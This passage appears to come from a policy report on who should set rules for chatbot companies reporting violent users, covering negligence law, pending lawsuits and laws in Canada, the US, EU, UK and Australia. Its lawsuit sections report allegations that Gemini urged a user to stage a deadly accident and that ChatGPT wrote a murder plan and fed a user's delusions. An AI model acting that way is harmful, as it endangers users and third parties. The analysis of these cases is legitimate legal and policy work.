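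Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. A federal agency also supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies' version would have no government oversight, and without a law requiring membership, a company that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its chatbot.

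The largest companies might also write rules that suit themselves. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on GIFCT's board and help fund the organization, while the other members elect up to two representatives. Lantern runs on a platform that Meta built. Large companies may deserve more say because they have the most users and experience, but they could also set requirements that only they can afford, such as keeping reviewers on duty day and night. Steel companies once packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep a competing plastic product out of a safety code, and the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that they could be liable under antitrust law.

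Smaller companies may have no say in a shared standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules require a proven ability to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale. Of the ten companies that received the prosecutors' letters about gun violence, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft belong. Perplexity, which did worst in the CCDH test, does not, and neither do DeepSeek and Character.AI. Even if the Forum's members agreed on a strict standard, a user they had all banned could still go to one of those three.

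## Should courts set the standard through lawsuits?

A court can impose a standard on companies that never agreed to one. Victims and bereaved families are suing chatbot companies over several deaths and attacks, and a ruling in their favour could put pressure on the whole industry. None of the cases described below has reached trial, and so far judges have mostly decided which claims can go ahead, which court should hear them and what evidence the public can see.

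### How a negligence case creates a rule

Suppose the company never reports Owen, and he shoots his manager on Friday. The manager's family could sue the company for negligence. They would have to prove that the company owed the manager a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach caused the shooting, and that they suffered harm.

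A judge decides whether the duty exists, and a jury usually decides the rest. The decision on duty matters most to other companies, because a ruling by a state's highest court binds every lower court in that state. A jury's verdict binds only the parties, though competitors and their insurers would notice the cost.

A court could find a chatbot company's referral threshold unreasonable and hold the company liable even if every competitor used the same threshold. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but a federal appeals court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

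Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. In the earlier invented example, the company referred 1,081 people and police visits stopped about eight attacks, so each referral had roughly a 0.75% chance of stopping one. If an attack does $10 million of harm, the average referral prevents about $75,000 of expected harm, and under the formula a company would be careless not to make a referral that costs less than that.

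But the burden should include the harm to the 1,000 innocent people in that example, and the company pays for little of that harm. Jurors would hear from the manager's family but not from those people. Jurors would also know that Owen went on to attack, which would make his messages look more alarming than they did on Wednesday.

### A patient's threat in 1969

The leading US case on warnings about dangerous people is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, the patient mentioned earlier, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. According to the court's opinion, he did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist and two colleagues wanted him confined and told the campus police, who let him go. The head of the psychiatry department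 then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that the therapists had a duty to warn her. After rehearing the case, the court replaced that ruling in 1976 with a broader duty to protect. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

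The majority wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients would stop confiding in therapists, which might increase violence. Critics of reporting rules for chatbots now make much the same argument.

The court did not extend the duty to the police, who had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. The therapists had told the police and still faced a lawsuit, so under *Tarasoff* calling the police does not always satisfy the duty. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

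California's legislature wrote the duty into a statute in 1985 and narrowed it to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Fifty years after the ruling, a therapist's obligations still depend on the state. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it and four have no such rule. Ten of the states that recognise the duty base it on court decisions rather than a statute.

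### Lior's proposal for a narrow duty

Lior argued in April 2026 that courts could extend the reasoning of *Tarasoff* to AI companies. A company may know about a danger that nobody else does, and it can act by restricting the account or alerting the police or an emergency contact. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), she suggests limiting the duty to cases that software has flagged and people have reviewed, starting with the most serious and credible threats.

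She considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because OpenAI's software flagged the messages and its staff read them. A court that accepted the duty would still have to decide whether banning the account was a reasonable response.

The company's relationship with the user is a harder problem. US law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not create the danger generally owes such a duty only if it has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. Poddar's treatment created such a relationship with his therapist, but Owen only has an account with the company and has accepted its terms of service. His manager's family could reply that the company trained the chatbot that answered him, could read his messages and could lock him out.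 They could also argue that the chatbot's replies made Owen more dangerous. If a court agreed, the company would have helped create the danger, and the family would not need to prove a special relationship.

A therapist sees dozens of patients and can ask them questions, while a chatbot company has millions of users and its reviewers see only text. Lior's trigger would reduce the number of cases by excluding conversations that nobody had reviewed, but it would not make the reviewers better at predicting violence.

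Lior thinks the duty is in one respect easier to justify for companies than for therapists, because companies owe their users less confidentiality. But by this reasoning, weak privacy is a reason for more reporting, and a company that promised strict confidentiality could argue that it owed less protection to the people its users threatened.

#### When the user names no victim

Many violent messages do not identify a victim, and courts have disagreed about whether a duty to protect can exist without an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had threatened no identifiable child. In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1980), a psychiatric patient fired a shotgun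 into a crowded nightclub. A federal court in Nebraska held that his therapists could owe a duty to people they should have foreseen he would endanger, even if they could not have identified those people.

Under *Thompson*, OpenAI might have owed no duty to the pupils in Tumbler Ridge. The shooter's first account reportedly concerned a shopping mall, so even a court that followed *Lipari* would have to decide whether a threat to people at a mall made an attack on a school foreseeable.

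#### The incentive not to look

Lior warns that a company liable only for what its staff have read has a reason to read less. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance now that the danger is well known. Her own case study, *Gavalas v. Google*, shows why that expectation matters. A father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. If no person reviewed those flags, her narrow duty would not apply.

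A court could close the gap by borrowing the "should have determined" part of *Tarasoff* and requiring companies to review serious flags within a reasonable time. Judges and juries would then decide how many reviewers companies need. Companies might respond by making their software less sensitive to raise fewer flags.

### The pending cases

The Tumbler Ridge suits form the largest group. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter to the police. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

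OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. The province itself sued in California. The press has not yet reported a ruling on the motions.

The choice of court could change the standard. The nearest Canadian precedent is *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which an accused man told a psychiatrist his own lawyer had hired that he planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the danger was serious, imminent and directed at an identifiable person or group. It allowed the psychiatrist to break confidentiality but did not decide that he had to.

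Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Lior writes that the accused gunman allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively. A Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting has sued, according to DeBois (2026) in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, from the legal news service Law360, reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the messages and banned the user.

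Jonathan Gavalas, the user in the Google case, was 36 when he killed himself in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini earlier sent his son to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and destroy all witnesses, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The suit concerns Gavalas's death, but the alleged plan would have endangered other people. Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it had made clear to him that it was an AI. Google moved to dismiss the suit in May, and the press has not reported a decision.

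The newest case, from November 2026, involves a North Carolina woman. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly fed her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. OpenAI has yet to answer the allegations in court.

### The companies' defences

#### Section 230

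Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In September 2026 a California federal judge used it to dismiss a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs may amend their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The defence is weaker for a chatbot's replies because they come from the company's own model, whereas other people made the apps, though courts have not settled the point.

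A claim that the company should have reported Owen is different, because Owen wrote the dangerous messages himself. The federal appeals court that covers California considered a similar claim in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman alleged that a website for models knew two men were using it to find and rape women but did not warn its users. The court held that Section 230 did not block her claim, because the website could have given a warning without removing or changing anyone's posts.

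A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the company owed a duty. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the same court found that a website owed no duty to a man who had used it to find a drug dealer, because its ordinary features had not created the danger. A plaintiff in a chatbot case would try to show that the chatbot's replies created the danger.

#### Free speech

Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. Character.AI and Google made this argument against a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the suit proceed. She wrote that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot) were speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must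 Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). Her ruling came early in the case and does not bind other judges.

Courts could accept that chatbot replies are speech and still allow some claims. Defamation, for example, is a claim about speech, and in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a defamation claim over statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, which no chatbot company would concede.

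The same dispute has arisen over the Florida State shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A First Amendment defence is weaker against a claim that a company failed to call the police, because that claim is not about what the chatbot said.

#### Causation

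The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to show that a report would probably have prevented the killings. *Tarasoff* shows why this is difficult, since the police knew about the threat and let Poddar go. OpenAI could also argue that the shooter's own decision to kill was the real cause. Courts often reject that argument when the crime is the very danger that the defendant had a duty to guard against, so the ruling on causation may depend on how the court rules on duty. In Garcia's case, Conway accepted at an early stage that the alleged defects in the app had made the harmful conversations possible. Coverage of the four newer groups of cases reports no ruling on causation yet.

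### Failure to warn or a defective product?

"Failure to warn" has two meanings in these cases. It can mean that a company failed to warn a victim or the police about a dangerous user, which is the sense used in *Tarasoff*. In product law, it means that the company failed to warn users that its product is dangerous. The Gavalas complaint includes the second kind of claim and also alleges that Gemini's design was defective.

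In a product claim, the plaintiff has to show that the design was unsafe, but does not usually have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the user. Plaintiffs often show that a design was unsafe by pointing to a safer one that the company could have used. The Canadian audit in which Claude refused requests that Gemini granted would be useful evidence that a safer design was possible.

| | Failure to protect a third person | Defective design |
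|---|---|---|
| What is in dispute | How staff handled a user they knew or should have known was dangerous | How the chatbot replied and what safeguards it had |
| Useful evidence | Flags, reviewers' notes, internal criteria | Safety tests, design decisions, competitors' results |
| Main legal obstacle | No settled duty to strangers | Doubt that a chatbot's output counts as a product |
| Standard it could produce | When to review, ban or refer a user | What the chatbot must refuse |

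Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product. Google makes a similar argument about Gemini, saying that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google also argues that the design flaws alleged in the complaint are really objections to what Gemini wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

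Conway took a middle position in Garcia's case. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that helps plan a murder, because the alleged defect is that the model wrote the plan.

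Lior prefers the negligence claim because a jury would only have to decide what the company knew and did, not why a model produced a particular reply. But a negligence claim is weaker where the company had no warning, and OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned. Lawyers therefore tend to combine the claims. In a November suit over a 13-year-old girl's self-harm, the plaintiff alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and a breach of California's law on companion chatbots, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center. If a jury simply awarded damages in such a case, other companies might not know which practice to change.

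### Compensation, evidence and delay

Lawsuits can get victims money, which an apology or an industry code would not. They can also force a company to hand over evidence. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed, The Canadian Press reported. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages on making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. By contrast, OpenAI is still contesting the order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner.

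Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not need to decide whether the Act could ever cover chatbots. If other courts ruled that it could not, companies would no longer need to meet the Act's emergency exception to refer a user to the police.

The logs will show what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote, but not necessarily why OpenAI decided against a referral. The plaintiffs can seek reviewers' notes and internal criteria through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Courts often let companies keep trade secrets from the public, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may read the criteria long before the public does.

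Lawsuits are a slow way to set a rule. Nearly seven years passed between Tarasoff's death and the 1976 ruling. Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI went to federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). OpenAI has already replaced the threshold at issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases, so a ruling on it may come years after the company stopped using it.

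Courts in different places may also disagree, as they did about therapists. A company in California could face one rule for a user in Florida and another for a victim in Canada. It might apply the most demanding rule everywhere, and one state's judges would then in effect set the threshold for users elsewhere.

Many cases will end without setting a rule. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled several suits by families, including Garcia's, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). No appeals court will review Conway's rulings in Garcia's case. Companies can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so the resulting precedents may favour them. A settlement can still pay a family sooner than a trial would.

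Lawsuits also push companies more toward reporting users than toward holding back. The family of a murdered person has a strong reason to sue over a missing report, while a user who was wrongly reported may have lost less and may never learn of it. Companies can also be sued over privacy, though. Two ChatGPT users are suing OpenAI in a proposed class action, alleging that it let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of private chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company could therefore be sued for reviewing either too little or too much. California's legislature addressed a similar problem for therapists by protecting them from damages if they make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. That statute covers only psychotherapists, so it doesn't protect chatbot companies.

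## Should legislatures and regulators set the standard?

A legislature can bind every company at once, without waiting for someone to be hurt and sue. Most chatbot laws so far deal with suicide and self-harm, and few legislatures have addressed threats to other people. The European Union's rules come closest to requiring companies to report violent users. Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate how a chatbot responds to someone who threatens violence and make companies disclose when they call the police, but it would not require them to call.

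### Four kinds of law

A law could deal with Owen's threat in several ways. It could require the company to report him to the police or a central clearinghouse. It could prescribe a response protocol, such as pausing the chat and giving him a crisis line's number. It could make the company publish its own rules, whatever they are. Or it could impose a general duty of care, under which the company must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and a regulator judges whether it has.

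| Design | What the company must do | Who sets the referral threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Report whatever meets a legal test | The legislature | US law on child sexual abuse material |
| Required response protocol | Take fixed steps when a user expresses intent | The company, unless the protocol covers the police | California's SB 243 |
| Required publication | Disclose its criteria and figures | The company | Section 58 of the Act proposed in Bill C-34 |
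| General duty of care | Reduce risks across the whole service | The company, under a regulator's supervision | The UK's Online Safety Act |

A duty of care enforced by a regulator differs from the duty to protect in *Tarasoff*, which concerned one dangerous patient and one victim. The regulator can act against a company with poor safeguards even if nobody has been harmed yet.

### What Bill C-34 would make a chatbot do

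Canada's *Bill C-34*, introduced in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The Act would cover chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have more users than a threshold the cabinet would set later. The cabinet could also add smaller services that pose a significant risk. ChatGPT and its main rivals would probably qualify because they can hold a friendly conversation over many sessions.

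Section 49 would require companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, including content that incites violence. Section 53 would require them to reduce the risk that it encourages suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

Under Section 51, if a user writes that he means to shoot his manager or kill himself, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to a suitable crisis service. The service would have to be available at that moment and let him talk to a human being.

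The section does not require a threat to be credible or imminent, so it could also apply to a man who types that he will kill his brother for borrowing the car. That matters less than it would for a police report, because interrupting the conversation does not by itself disclose what he wrote to anyone else. The section would still change how chatbots behave, since those in the Canadian audit rarely referred violent users to a crisis service.

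However, companies may struggle to find a suitable service. Suicide helplines are common, but few specialise in people who are afraid they will hurt someone else. Section 51 also does not specify how long the interruption must last or whether Owen could keep chatting afterwards. The Commission could answer such questions in regulations under section 52.

### Disclosing a threshold is not setting one

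Under section 58, each company would send the Commission a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide when to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications, the police forces that received them and the circumstances.

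Suppose one company reports anyone who mentions a grudge and a new gun, and another reports only users who name a victim and a day. Only the first would report Martin, who bought a rifle after his business failed. Both would comply with section 58 by publishing their rules, and a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. Publication would let users compare companies and let journalists ask awkward questions, but whether Martin was reported would still depend on which chatbot he used.

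The public would also see less than the Commission. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each police notification, and companies may withhold trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information. A company might argue that its detailed criteria fall under that exception. Section 58 does not specifically require the figures needed to calculate an error rate, such as how many flags the reviewers dismissed, but the Commission could add that requirement by regulation.

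Section 17 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury to another person. This test is much broader than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold, and Martin's messages might meet it. The Commission could still choose a narrower test in its guidelines.

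These guidelines would create a common but voluntary threshold, because section 83 allows penalties for breaking the Act, a regulation or an order, but not for ignoring guidelines. The Commission might try to impose a reporting duty through section 52, which lets it prescribe measures for users who express an intention to kill or injure someone. But under section 128, the minister is to recommend later whether companies should have to notify the police, which suggests that the government means to leave that decision to Parliament.

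### Penalties

The Commission could impose a penalty for a violation of up to C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of C$20 billion, the maximum would be C$600 million. Each further day the violation continued would count as a separate violation. Defying an order from the Commission would be an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. The company would have a defence if it had taken proper care to prevent the breach.

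The Commission could also summon witnesses, demand documents and send inspectors. OpenAI is still contesting an order to give information to British Columbia's privacy commissioner. A regulator with power over a company's safety plan might get answers sooner, though companies could challenge its decisions in court too.

Section 66 would protect the identity of employees who tell the Commission about their employer's failings. That could have helped the OpenAI staff who reportedly wanted to alert Canadian authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But section 65 gives "a person in Canada" the right to make such submissions, so a reviewer in San Francisco might not qualify.

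### Decisions left for later

In testimony titled *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told a House of Commons committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to be made by the cabinet and 31 by the Commission. He supports the duty to act responsibly but objects to so much uncertainty. For chatbots, the open questions include which services the Act covers and what those services must do when a user threatens violence.

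It makes sense to leave some details to a regulator, because it can change a rule faster than Parliament can amend an Act and nobody yet knows the best threshold. But the public would have less say over the police guidelines than over regulations. The Commission must publish proposed regulations and invite comments, but it doesn't have to do this for guidelines. Before issuing the police guidelines, it must consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner, and explain why if it rejects the privacy commissioner's advice, but it doesn't have to consult anyone who treats violent or suicidal people.

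The minister would have to begin a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and report to Parliament within a year of finishing it. The report would have to analyse how effectively the companies' measures get dangerous content to the police, but not how many harmless people the companies report. Parliament would need to know both to decide whether to make reporting mandatory.

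### Too weak for British Columbia, too strong for its critics

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked the reporting requirement the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She said the responsible federal minister, Marc Miller, had told her that guidelines would set out the companies' responsibility to report. The province would get much of what it wanted if companies followed the guidelines, but ignoring them would not by itself bring a penalty, only bad publicity.

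Civil-liberties groups instead fear excessive monitoring and reporting. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in an Epoch Times opinion piece that companies could comply with section 51 only by monitoring every conversation. He expects the threat of large penalties to make them report doubtful cases, giving police private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

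Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. That only partly answers Neilson, because section 51 depends on the company recognising what a user intends. A chatbot already processes every message to reply, so a company could train it to interrupt the chat without showing the message to staff. But the company would probably keep records of the interruptions to prove to the Commission that the system worked, and the police might later seek those records.

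Neilson's argument about penalties is stronger for interruptions than for police reports. A company could be fined for failing to interrupt Owen, which gives it a reason to interrupt too often, but it could not be fined merely for failing to report him unless a later regulation required reporting. Neilson also describes section 51 as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. But in the House of Commons text, the chatbot directs the user to the service and need not send the conversation anywhere.

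The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that online platforms could suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026). The bill protects chatbot users from this less than it protects social media users. Social media companies need not take measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately" limit expression, but the chatbot duties in sections 49 to 54 have no such exception. The Commission would, however, have to consider freedom of expression when it wrote regulations and guidelines. Parliament could give crime novelists more certainty by adding the same exception to the chatbot duties.

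Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also constrains the bill. Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. Parliament may limit these rights if it can justify the limits in a free and democratic society. A law that required companies to report users would be harder to justify than guidelines, especially if it also pressed companies to search. That pressure would raise much the same problem as it does under the US Fourth Amendment.

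By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller says he is open to changes, and the governing Liberals have the majority to decide which ones pass. Much of the debate has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16 and how to define hate speech. Section 17 seems to have drawn little debate, although it would produce the first public guidance on when a chatbot company should call the Canadian police.

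### Protocols and duties in the United States

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Rogers (2026). It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and to publish its details. The chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not require any response to a user who threatens someone else.

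New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A separate New York bill would also have covered threats of physical harm to others, but the legislature left those threats out of the law it passed.

A California bill from 2026 would have closed this gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a two-stage protocol for users who credibly express an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. The first time, the chatbot warns the user and refers them to the 988 suicide and crisis line. If the user does so again within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying until a human moderator has read the messages in context, chosen a response and recorded the reasons.

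Under that version, Owen would get a warning for his threat on Wednesday. If he repeated it on Thursday, the chat would stop and a human moderator would have to read what he had written. The moderator could suspend his account or notify the authorities, depending on the company's published policy. If he made the threat only once, the bill would not require anyone to read it, however specific it was. The protocol therefore works better for a person who keeps returning to the same thoughts than for one who announces a plan and logs off.

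A trade group for cable and broadband companies opposed AB 1988 because it thought the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. The definition matters because people may reveal violent plans to a general-purpose chatbot as well as to one sold as a friend. According to the committee's analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini can also count as companion chatbots.

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most chatbot bills rely on state attorneys general and civil penalties for enforcement, but many would also let individuals sue. One Tennessee proposal would make some violations a serious felony.

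Congress has concentrated on children and catastrophic risks. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April, would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit violence or harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The bill covers what chatbots write and would not require companies to report a teenager's threat. Senators have also discussed a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Because that duty would be aimed at catastrophes, it might not cover an attack on one person, such as a manager at a furniture warehouse.

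Some campaigners want to restrict what companies can report to the police. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would stop companies from giving law enforcement access to chats without a proper warrant. Without an exception for emergencies, such a law would prevent a company from sending the police Owen's messages on Wednesday night. A warrant would protect Martin better than a company's discretion does, but the police can't ask a judge for one if nobody has told them about the threat.

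### Rules in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones, and does not separately require the threat to be imminent. Article 8 bars governments from requiring services to monitor everything they store, so companies do not have to search for threats to report.

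It is unclear how far Article 18 applies to chatbots. It covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, at their request, as social networks plainly do. A chatbot company also stores Owen's messages, but mainly so that its own model can answer them. If a court decided that this was hosting, chatbot companies would already have a duty to report some threats in Europe. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2026) sees the EU law as one of the models for Bill C-34, but the bill's drafters did not copy its reporting duty.

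The UK's Online Safety Act follows the duty-of-care model. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue. Parliament designed the Act for search engines and services where users see each other's content, so it covered some chatbots but not others. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. The Act provides for mandatory reporting of child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, but not of violent threats.

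Australia relies on industry codes and standards that its eSafety Commissioner can enforce. Since March 2026, the codes have required AI companion services to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children. Separate standards require some online services to alert the police to a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety, but only when the evidence comes from child-exploitation or pro-terror material. Owen's messages are neither, so these standards would not require a service to report them.

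| Place | Must the company report a user's threat to kill someone? | Main rule for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, under Bill C-34 | No, but guidelines would state when it should | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to a crisis service |
| California and New York | No | Protocol for suicide and self-harm |
| European Union | Possibly, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | Varies with the type of service |
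| United Kingdom | No | Duties on illegal content, which the government plans to extend |
| Australia | Only for some services and types of material | Protection of children from harmful material |

### Reporting a chatbot's failure

Laws on "AI incidents" are meant to get products fixed, though they can sound as if they cover threats by users. When a company tells a regulator that its chatbot helped a user plan an attack, the regulator may not need the user's name to get the product fixed. The police would need to know who Owen is, because the aim of reporting him is to stop an attack.

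The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, including those that lead to a death. In the United States, a House bill introduced in June would make developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Neither measure would require a developer to tell the police that Owen had a gun.

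Incident reports could improve a standard on dangerous intent by revealing which safeguards failed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined rules in jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. The rules included no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that were each too small to report. A company might therefore not have to report that its chatbot had helped an attacker if the police stopped the attack.

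### What child-abuse reporting shows about a clearinghouse

For more than two decades, the United States has required companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know is on their services. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives federal money. The center's staff work out where the suspect or victim is, add any information they have and pass the report to the police. In the United States, it often goes to one of 61 regional task forces. In 2023, the center marked almost 64,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

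A similar body for threats would give companies one place to send a report, even on a Saturday night, so they wouldn't have to look up the police force for Owen's town. Its trained staff could compare reports from several companies and find that one man had threatened the same manager on three chatbots. They could also publish figures that didn't depend on each company's way of counting.

The child-abuse system also shows what can go wrong. For a 2024 study, Grossman and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people from the police, technology companies, the center and other organisations. They found that officers were overwhelmed and could not tell which reports to investigate first. A report that would lead to a person who was abusing a child could look as minor as one about someone who had shared an offensive meme. Estimates of the share of US reports that led to an arrest ranged from about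 5% to 8%.

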